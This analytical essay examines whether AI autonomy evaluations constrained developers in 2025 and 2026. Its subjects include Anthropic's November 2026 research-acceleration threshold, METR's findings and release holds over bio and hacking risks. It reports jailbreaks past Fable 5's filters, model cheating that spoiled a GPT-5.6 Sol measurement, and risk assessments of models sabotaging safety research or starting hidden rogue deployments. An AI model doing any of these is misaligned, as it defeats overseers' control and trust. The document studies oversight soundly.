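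Some evidence supports Anthropic. Given the size of the rewrite, it probably began well before the scores for Opus 4.6 came in. The new policy also requires regular risk reports on all of the company's models, whether or not any has crossed a threshold. Anthropic declared the new threshold met less than nine months later, so it hadn't set the threshold out of reach.

The charge that companies moved the goalposts is therefore weak for the test scores but fairly strong for the promises they attached to those scores. Anthropic's handling of Opus 4.6 suggests a better way to revise a threshold. When it released Opus 4.5, before it knew how the next model would score, Anthropic decided how it would respond to an unclear result, and it followed that plan with Opus 4.6. If a company announced replacement tests and thresholds equally early and kept the old consequences until the replacements took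 effect, critics would find it much harder to accuse it of choosing a threshold that its newest model was already below.

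## What changed when Anthropic met its AI research threshold in November 2026?

On November 10, 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Defenders of evaluations hope that reaching an autonomy threshold will lead a company to slow down, and no other case comes as close to that. But Anthropic's policy didn't require the delay, and Amodei gave other reasons for it.

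### Two ways to meet the threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold in Anthropic's policy that autumn. Anthropic could meet it in either of two ways. The first was to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second, which Anthropic relied on in November, concerned how fast its models were improving.

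Under the second test, a year must bring as much progress as two years would have at the baseline pace. Anthropic compares its pace with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without AI's help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so hiring more people or buying more chips isn't enough. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to speed up progress further.

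Anthropic need not wait for the doubling to happen, because the test's wording is "observe or expect." Benchmarks measure finished models, months after the research behind them. If research speeds up in January and a model built on it takes six months to train and test, the benchmark trend can't change before July, and it takes several more models to tell a change from noise. A company that waited for proof might act a year late. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation.

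Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Models improve because developers use more computing power to train them and because better methods get more out of that power. If each normally supplies half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its Anthropic project, puts the figure at roughly 2.5 to 3 times in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

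Better methods in turn depend on researchers' work and on experiments, which also use computing power. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

$$\text{rate of improvement in methods} \propto \sqrt{\text{research labor} \times \text{computing power for experiments}}$$

With the same computing power for experiments, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labor. Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 times after allowing for uncertainty about the first step, then raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic staff informally reported that internal models were speeding them up about 12 times. Programmers have previously misjudged how much AI speeds them up, so the match with Cotra's estimate may be luck. But in February, the median respondent to Anthropic's staff survey had reported only a doubling of productivity.

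### What the policy asks of Anthropic

Zinner describes several plans Anthropic has for the threshold. The most distinctive is a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it records critical AI development work and uses AI to search for security threats and worrying behavior by human or AI insiders. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic assessments of its models' alignment. It wants its own staff to be better at finding jailbreaks than everyone in its established bug-bounty programs combined. Its risk reports are supposed to describe progress on these plans, subject to outside review.

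The policy includes more demanding measures only as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In February, it had already dropped its promise to pause. Meeting the threshold therefore called for more monitoring, research and reporting, but didn't oblige Anthropic to delay a training run or hold back a model.

### The months before the declaration

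| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic published a risk report covering the period to July 15, and put the speedup at less than a factor of two |
| Mid-September | Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down |
| September 22 | METR published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 |
| October 26 | Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice an acceleration until after it had happened |
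| November 2 | Anthropic added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| November 5 | METR published its assessment of Anthropic's progress and its review of the August report |
| November 9 | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| November 10 | Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold |
| November 19 | Anthropic's shares began trading |
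| November 30 | Amodei announced the training delay and other measures |

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had a public version and a fuller private one that METR could read. Anthropic wrote in the public version that leading indicators pointed to a less than twofold speedup. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI explained the acceleration in 2025, but thought its models had become a key reason the faster pace continued.

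*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

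The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two. But readers would naturally have assumed a wider margin, so this is a good example of the below-threshold findings that critics say sound safer than the evidence behind them. It is harder to find anyone the finding reassured. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the document as a warning about early signs of acceleration. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that most coverage led with another rating in the report, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which Anthropic had raised from "very low" to "low".

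The evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that METR published in September couldn't show whether Anthropic had met the threshold, because its five tasks measured what one model can do and the threshold concerns how fast a series of models is improving. Only Anthropic's records can show that rate, including its scores for models that nobody outside the company has seen.

Mowshowitz reports that the estimated speedup was 1.5 or more in the Opus 5.5 system card and about 1.7 in the card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models. Adding the latest unreleased models raised it to about 1.9. With only the public models, a skeptic could still argue that the first Mythos model was a single jump and not a lasting change of pace.

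### What METR found

Between mid-August and late October, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working at Anthropic, and they interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

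Because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, the main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent speedup isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

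METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not extend to messier work. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

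On these findings, AI's share of the speedup and the prospect of more acceleration both seem to satisfy the policy, so the remaining question is whether the pace had doubled. If the AECI interval is read roughly as a set of probabilities, there was about a 40 percent chance that the true figure exceeded two. The policy's comparison is also a little stricter than METR's. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses Anthropic's fastest sustained progress made without significant help from AI. The measurements were too imprecise to settle whether the pace had doubled, which is a good reason to let expectations count.

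In its review of Anthropic's August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". But Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it by then.

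Cotra went further than METR and concluded from the public report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra was judging the situation in early November instead of mid-July, so this conclusion doesn't contradict the researchers' leanings. Cotra had not seen the redacted evidence either.

If the threshold was crossed by July 15, Anthropic declared it almost four months late. METR judged that the models of that time posed little risk of catastrophe, so the delay probably did little direct harm. But it would have postponed any closer monitoring that Anthropic planned for the threshold, and a delay of months matters more when progress is speeding up.

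METR had no obvious wish to find an acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected a substantial one, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR is a little more credible as an evaluator because its finding surprised its own team.

### A model below the threshold and a company above it

Anthropic wrote in its November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. The next day, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

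As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But a threshold of this kind probably couldn't stop a release. The speedup comes from all of a company's models together, so each new model can be below the threshold while the company is above it. Defenders therefore can't count November 9 as an example of a release being held back, and critics can't count it as a broken promise, since the policy wouldn't have required Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.2 even if the company had declared the threshold met a day earlier.

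In its declaration, Anthropic did not identify the future models it had in mind, or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when. It wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that further reports would follow. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The November 10 filing omitted an earlier sentence stating that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

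### The measures of November 30

Amodei's announcement covered three restrictions with different purposes.

| Measure | Reason Anthropic gave | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A delay to pretraining of the next model, from November to January | To improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment | At least six weeks, and longer if progress is unsatisfactory |
| A pause in the general release of new frontier models | Anthropic's filters against misuse weren't good enough for more capable models | Until the filters improve |
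| A wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | A first step toward a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors | 14 days after training each such model, as an experiment |

Pretraining is the first large stage of building a model, so delaying it affects a model that customers wouldn't have seen for some time. The release pause affects models closer to launch. Some news reports treated the two as the same. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), for example, described a six-week delay to the model's release.

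*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had decided not to train its next generation of models until its alignment and security met a higher standard. No incident had prompted the decision, which Amodei called proactive. The quoted passage doesn't mention the research threshold.

Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had limited its own use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. The limit got much less attention than the training delay, but it fits the concerns behind autonomy evaluations better than the release pause does, because it restricts use inside the company. CyberScoop quotes the statement, but the quotation doesn't identify the model or a test result that led to the limit.

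*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months. Most came from teams that build or run its models, and more than 100 others were about to follow. This may be the biggest sacrifice on the list, because those people would otherwise have been making Anthropic's models more capable.

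### Did the threshold cause any of this?

Anthropic paused releases because it found its misuse filters inadequate and wanted to improve them first. Someone had to assess the filters to find that out, so the pause is good evidence that testing can restrain a release, but it isn't evidence about autonomy tests.

The 14-day wait is much more closely related to the threshold, because it slows the use of each new model to build the next one. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei presented it as a small first step toward preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Amodei wants lawmakers to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and the 14-day wait also serves as a demonstration for them. Anthropic might have adopted it for that reason alone.

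It is hard to tell whether meeting the threshold caused the training delay. The delay came soon after the declaration, and its two aims, better security and better alignment, are also among the policy's plans for the threshold. Both aims make sense if AI is accelerating research, since a stolen model would help the thief build better ones and a misaligned model would have more influence over its successors. But several other explanations also fit the delay.

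Securities law is a strong explanation for the declaration. A company selling shares has to disclose important risks and can be liable if it misleads investors, and companies commonly amend their filings after comments from regulators. Anthropic changed its account of the threshold on November 2 and again on November 10. After METR published its findings on November 5, it would have been awkward for Anthropic to keep telling investors, without saying more, that no current model exceeded the threshold. Securities law would also explain why the news appeared in a filing instead of a public announcement. It can't explain the training delay, though, since disclosure rules don't govern when a company trains a model.

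If that account is right, METR's findings made it riskier for Anthropic to stay vague, and the share sale also gave the company a legal reason to be precise. This is an inference from the dates. Anthropic had most of the same data before METR did, and had already acknowledged in a private August report that the speedup might exceed two.

Amodei's September essay is a better rival explanation for the delay, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic acted alone. He was calling for the industry to slow down two months before Anthropic declared the threshold met, and according to Brinsa his first concern was that AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI. But he mostly asked for collective action. Of the essay's three steps, Anthropic committed to taking only one alone, admitting embedded evaluators, while governments and industry were to set the pace together. By late November, Anthropic had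 delayed a training run by itself.

Pressure from critics and politicians might constrain Anthropic. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, some because they thought it had pushed the industry toward recursive self-improvement. On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

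Democrats had just won control of Congress after a campaign in which AI was a major issue, and their House leader had promised to prioritize regulating it. One LessWrong commenter noticed that the six weeks would end at about the time the new Congress was seated, and suspected a ruse.

Pressure and evaluation overlap as causes, because an evaluation can restrain a company by giving its critics something to cite, even if the company's own policy requires nothing. Critics who worry about recursive self-improvement have a stronger case when an independent evaluator reports that AI has roughly doubled a company's pace. The Associated Press noted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) that the announcement came weeks after METR's report. But nobody has shown that METR's findings prompted the protests, and several of the resignations came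 earlier.

The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it seemed. Another LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. One commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Another pointed to the staff transfers, which are harder to explain as ordinary scheduling, but also claimed that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by a similar amount that autumn. If so, Anthropic lost little ground to its main rival.

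Anthropic's share price showed no sign that the announcement was a large commercial sacrifice. It rose about 7 percent when the market opened, eleven days after the company completed a share sale that raised $81 billion. Investors may have valued the added safety, or they may have been reacting to other news.

These explanations make the delay weaker evidence of constraint. In the earlier illustration, a company that ignored its thresholds had a 10 percent chance of holding back anyway, and one hold raised the probability of constraint from 50 to 89 percent. If a company facing protests, resignations and a hostile Congress had a 40 percent chance of announcing a delay whatever its tests showed, the same hold would raise the probability only to 67 percent.

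Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, fairly summarizes Anthropic's record. The company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice for reasons that outsiders can't easily see. The most likely explanation for November is that Anthropic's internal data, which showed AI speeding up its research, led to both the declaration and the delay. METR's work helped make that public. There is little evidence that meeting the threshold itself had any further effect.

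The date when Anthropic decided to postpone the training run would help test whether declaring the threshold met caused the delay. The company had planned to start the run in November, so its managers may have postponed it before the declaration. In that case the declaration can't have caused the delay, although the data behind it still could have.

### How much time the delay buys

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, used their model to estimate how long the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities, and got a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

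The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Researchers can keep improving their methods with smaller experiments, so a run that starts in January should benefit from six more weeks of ideas. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. He and his colleagues want AI research to pause as soon as possible, which gives them a reason to stress how little a six-week delay achieves, but the basic point that research can continue while one run is postponed doesn't depend on their politics.

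The 14-day wait delays automation more in their model, even though it is shorter, because it applies again to each new AI model. If Anthropic kept the wait in place while AI took over AI research, full automation of that research would come a median of about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants lawmakers to require would postpone these milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. Those figures assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland considers generous.

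Amodei's claim and the forecast can both be right, because falling six weeks behind a rival matters to a company even if the world gets dangerous AI at nearly the same time. The forecast also doesn't capture the whole benefit of the delay. Anthropic said it was waiting for security and alignment reasons, so even two or three days could help a lot if the model's weights are much harder to steal in January than they would have been in November. The delay will have achieved very little if Anthropic starts the run with much the same protections.

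## Were releases restricted in the same years for other reasons?

Between May 2025 and July 2026, fears about biological weapons or hacking changed five AI releases. No one cited an autonomy evaluation as a reason for any of the five changes. Tests can therefore affect a release, which makes it harder to explain why autonomy tests had so little effect.

| Model | Main danger | What changed | Time held back |
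|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Biological weapons | New filters and tighter security | No announced delay |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biological weapons | New filters, monitoring and bans | No announced delay |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hacking | Access for selected partners only | Nine weeks until the public got a similar model |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Hacking | Withdrawal under a government order, then a better filter | June 12 to July 1 |
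| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Probably hacking | Limited preview at the government's request | June 26 to July 9 |

### The biological cases of 2025

Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some of Anthropic's tests that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from it found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold of being able to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use such weapons.

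Anthropic added filters, which are AI models that read each conversation as it happens and block a narrow range of weapons information. It also added more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public contest the company had run to test an earlier version of the filters. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four got past them on all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. Anthropic cautioned that the filters it deployed were smaller and might be easier to beat.

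After launching Sonnet 3.7 but before knowing how Opus 4 would score, the company decided to prepare these safeguards. That is probably why it released Opus 4 without an announced delay. Sonnet 3.7's results, which showed some improvement on weapons tasks, were therefore much of the reason for the safeguards.

Two months later, Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI had classified as "High" for biological risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed test results. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. It did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI had no proof of danger, but its earlier models had been close to High, and it reasoned that several small gains could together raise a model to that level.

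OpenAI put two filters around the agent. A fast one picks out conversations about biology, and a slower one determines whether the user may see the answer. On deliberately difficult examples, the slower filter caught 84 percent of the material it should have caught. OpenAI also scanned conversations for people trying to make a biological threat, so it could ban them. Before the launch, Britain's AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked across a wide range of questions. OpenAI patched them all and announced no delay.

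The same system card reported that the agent was no better than earlier models at software engineering and AI research tasks. OpenAI had a new biological result to act on but no new autonomy result, so this case can't show that it took autonomy less seriously than biological risk.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic declined to make its most capable model, Mythos Preview, generally available. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's comparison of the model with Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Mythos Preview had also found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser.

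According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Anthropic first gave the model to 12 partners, then to about 40 more American software companies, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers did. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with much stronger filters, to the public.

At nine weeks without general sales, this is the most expensive voluntary hold among these cases, though it may also have had some commercial value. Willison points out that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, although he thought the caution was warranted.

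Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that it had withheld the model largely because of its hacking skills, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't required this. It did not cite autonomy results as a reason. It judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but it was less confident than it had been about any earlier model. Progress had risen above the previous trend, which Anthropic attributed to factors other than AI's help with research.

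Hacking ability and autonomy overlap, though. Mythos Preview was dangerous partly because it could find a flaw and build an attack without help, and autonomy evaluations measure similar skills. Anthropic worried mainly about what people would do with those skills if it released the model, so it treated the results as evidence about misuse. Defenders of autonomy evaluations can fairly say that the model's ability to work alone contributed to this hold, but they can't credit the autonomy thresholds for it.

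### The June 2026 withdrawal

Three days after Fable 5's public release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to the model or to Mythos 5, a version with fewer filters for trusted partners. Anthropic couldn't quickly check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this during a White House call on another subject, and officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials.

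Officials may also have relied on other evidence. Fortune (2026) mentions concerns about unauthorized Chinese access. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had recently given about 50 more organizations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), one of the legal grounds was the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services.

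The government did not publish the order or its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter contained no specifics and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's later tests, much weaker models could identify the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

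If that is right, Amazon's demonstration was poor evidence that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous. But an official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they fell below the bar that Mythos had set. Officials were probably worried about what Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed more badly, and any jailbreak would make such a failure seem more likely.

Politics may also have mattered. Anthropic had fought the Pentagon over military use of its models, and Just Security reported speculation that the government was targeting the company. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* instead blamed Anthropic's response to the flaw.

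Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Government researchers tested the filter, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30.

This episode is discouraging for people who want careful evaluation to govern releases. British and American government testers had helped probe Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government hadn't objected to the release. Then a finding reached the Treasury secretary almost by accident, and the model was off the market within about a day. The finding had that effect because it reached someone with the power to act, while nobody with comparable power had been waiting for METR's results.

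### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to its "trusted partners" (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had asked for the limit. Officials gave no public evidence for the request. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI as calling the limit a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a process for future releases under a new executive order on cybersecurity.

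That makes hacking the most likely concern. OpenAI rated the models High for hacking and biological risk, but found that they couldn't carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. It set the cyber filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, to block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. METR's inconclusive report on Sol's autonomy came out on the day the preview began, but there is no sign that it influenced the government.

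The request also came two weeks after the order against Anthropic. Having just seen its rival lose two products, the company had good reason to agree, regardless of its own test results.

### Explaining the contrast

Part of the contrast reflects different results. ChatGPT agent had improved at biology but not at AI research. Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessor at hacking, but Anthropic thought it was still below the AI research threshold. Companies also treated uncertainty about biological risks and autonomy differently. Uncertainty was enough for Anthropic and OpenAI to add biological safeguards, but OpenAI still rated GPT-5.6 Sol below High for self-improvement after METR failed to get a reliable measurement of its autonomy.

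The cost of responding explains much of this. Suppose a company thinks a model has a probability *p* of being dangerous, that a dangerous model would do harm *H*, and that a precaution costing *C* would prevent the harm. The precaution is worth taking when

$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

In a made-up example, the harm *H* is 100, a filter costs 1 and withholding the model costs 30. The filter is worth adding if the chance of danger is above 1 percent, and withholding the model is worthwhile only if it is above 30 percent. If the company counts only a fifth of the harm, because most of it would fall on other people, those thresholds rise to 5 percent and 150 percent. The chance of danger can't exceed 100 percent, so the company would never withhold the model voluntarily.

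These releases fit that account well. Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent launched with filters and no announced delay. Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the public until it had better filters, and a new filter helped bring Fable 5 back. Anthropic also meant its November 2026 pause on general releases to last until its filters improved.

Filters are much less useful against autonomy risks. A request to speed up a training run looks much the same whether or not the result will be dangerous, and refusing all such requests would make the model useless for research. With sabotage, the threat is the model itself, so blocking bad requests from users doesn't help much. A company can monitor what its agents do, but if that isn't enough, it has few options short of using the model less. The company is therefore more tempted to interpret an unclear autonomy result as "below threshold".

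Cyberattacks have clearer victims than faster AI research does, which helps explain the government's behavior. Herrera and Nolan report that the Treasury secretary was leading the response to Mythos largely because attacks using it could threaten the global financial system. Banks and software companies can recognize that danger, call officials and use any extra time to patch their systems. Faster AI research has no obvious victims to complain, and it is less clear how they would use the extra time if it did. This explanation fits the biological cases less well, because companies acted on experts' accounts of what might happen, without similar pressure from potential victims.

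Autonomy thresholds also seem higher. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if it gives one novice meaningful help, but the High level for self-improvement requires a capable assistant for every researcher at the company. OpenAI's framework applies the same standard of severe harm to both, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A novice with a pathogen could cause that harm fairly directly, while a faster research program could cause it only through what the research produced. The higher threshold may therefore be reasonable, but it means a biological finding will usually affect a release first.

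The height of the autonomy threshold can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic also has a lower one, which Mythos Preview met. The lower threshold covers models that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive systems, and that are moderately capable of acting on their own and hiding it. Anthropic thinks several earlier models would have met it too. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic responded by publishing a separate risk assessment, which rated the danger as very low but higher than before. At the lower biological threshold, by contrast, Anthropic applies filters whenever it can't be confident that a model is below it.

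### Is release the wrong point of control?

For some autonomy risks, acting only at release is too late because the company is already using the model internally. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on February 24, six weeks before announcing that it wouldn't release the model to the public. By the time Anthropic published its risk assessment, it was using the model heavily for coding, generating data and other work. The assessment described the risk that a model could tamper with an organization's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Withholding Mythos Preview from customers did not reduce that risk within Anthropic.

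The same is true of automated research. Withholding a model may even speed up such research, because the developer can use the computing power that would have served customers to build a successor.

Release still matters for other autonomy risks. It puts a model to work in thousands of other organizations, where it could also tamper with systems, gives more people the chance to help it copy itself, and lets rival developers use it for their own research. Restricting release can reduce these risks, so failing to do so after an alarming autonomy result would still count against a company. But the lack of release restrictions so far is weaker evidence about whether autonomy tests constrain companies than it would be for biology or hacking tests, because some of the most useful restrictions would apply before release and outsiders might never see them.

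Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, so Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before giving it to staff widely, which it had not done for any earlier model. The company wanted some assurance that the model wouldn't damage its internal systems. Among these cases, this review came closest to a hold on autonomy grounds.

A day was probably too short. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had found oversights late in its evaluation. These could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities and to put too much trust in monitoring the model's written reasoning.

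## How free are evaluators to publish findings a company dislikes?

When a company uses a powerful model internally, outsiders can learn how dangerous the model is only from the company and any evaluators it lets in. In 2026 METR published several findings that the companies it evaluated must have disliked. But the companies still controlled how much of the evidence readers saw, and any of them could decline to invite METR back.

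### How blocked findings mislead readers

Suppose that 20 of 100 new models are dangerous. An honest evaluator writes alarming reports on 16 of the dangerous models and, by mistake, on 8 of the safe ones. The other 76 reports are reassuring, but 4 of them are about dangerous models, so a model with a reassuring report has about a 5 percent chance of being dangerous.

Now suppose companies block half of the alarming reports. Each reassuring report is as reliable as before, but the published reports as a whole are misleading because readers see 12 alarming reports instead of 24, alongside the same 76 reassuring ones.

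Readers can partly correct for this, but only if they know that an evaluation took place. If the companies block alarming reports at random, 8 of the 12 missing reports are about dangerous models, so a model whose report is missing has a two-in-three chance of being dangerous.

Softening reports is worse for readers than blocking them. If companies got those 12 reports rewritten as reassuring ones, readers would see 88 reassuring reports, 12 of them about dangerous models. The chance that a reassuring report was about a dangerous model would be 14 percent instead of 5, and no reports would appear to be missing.

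### The terms METR has accepted

METR's agreements have given companies quite different powers over what it publishes.

| METR's work | Published in 2026 | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report on four companies | May | Remove or anonymize its own non-public information, or leave without any announcement | METR published without needing approval of the text |
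| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | June | Approve or refuse the report | METR published that cheating had made its measurement unreliable |
| Evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Review and edit METR's draft | METR signed off on the final text |
| Review of Anthropic's case on misalignment | October | Veto the review or remove any part of it | Anthropic removed nothing |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic | November | Remove any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

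The terms did not steadily improve. Anthropic had a veto over the October review, although METR had published the Frontier Risk Report months earlier with no such veto. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had agreed to do the October review before Anthropic announced better terms. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but didn't change any conclusions.

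An unused veto can still influence a report, because evaluators know about it while they write. But the statement that Anthropic removed nothing is useful, because without it readers couldn't distinguish a report the company left alone from one it cut heavily.

### What METR left out of the Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored them. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

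METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them very hard to shut down. It sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication but didn't ask for their approval. This was an improvement on earlier agreements, some of which had required approval.

METR was frank about the arrangement's weaknesses. A company could withdraw any time before approving the use of its information, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. Four companies finished, but readers cannot tell whether any others started and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies removed other interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

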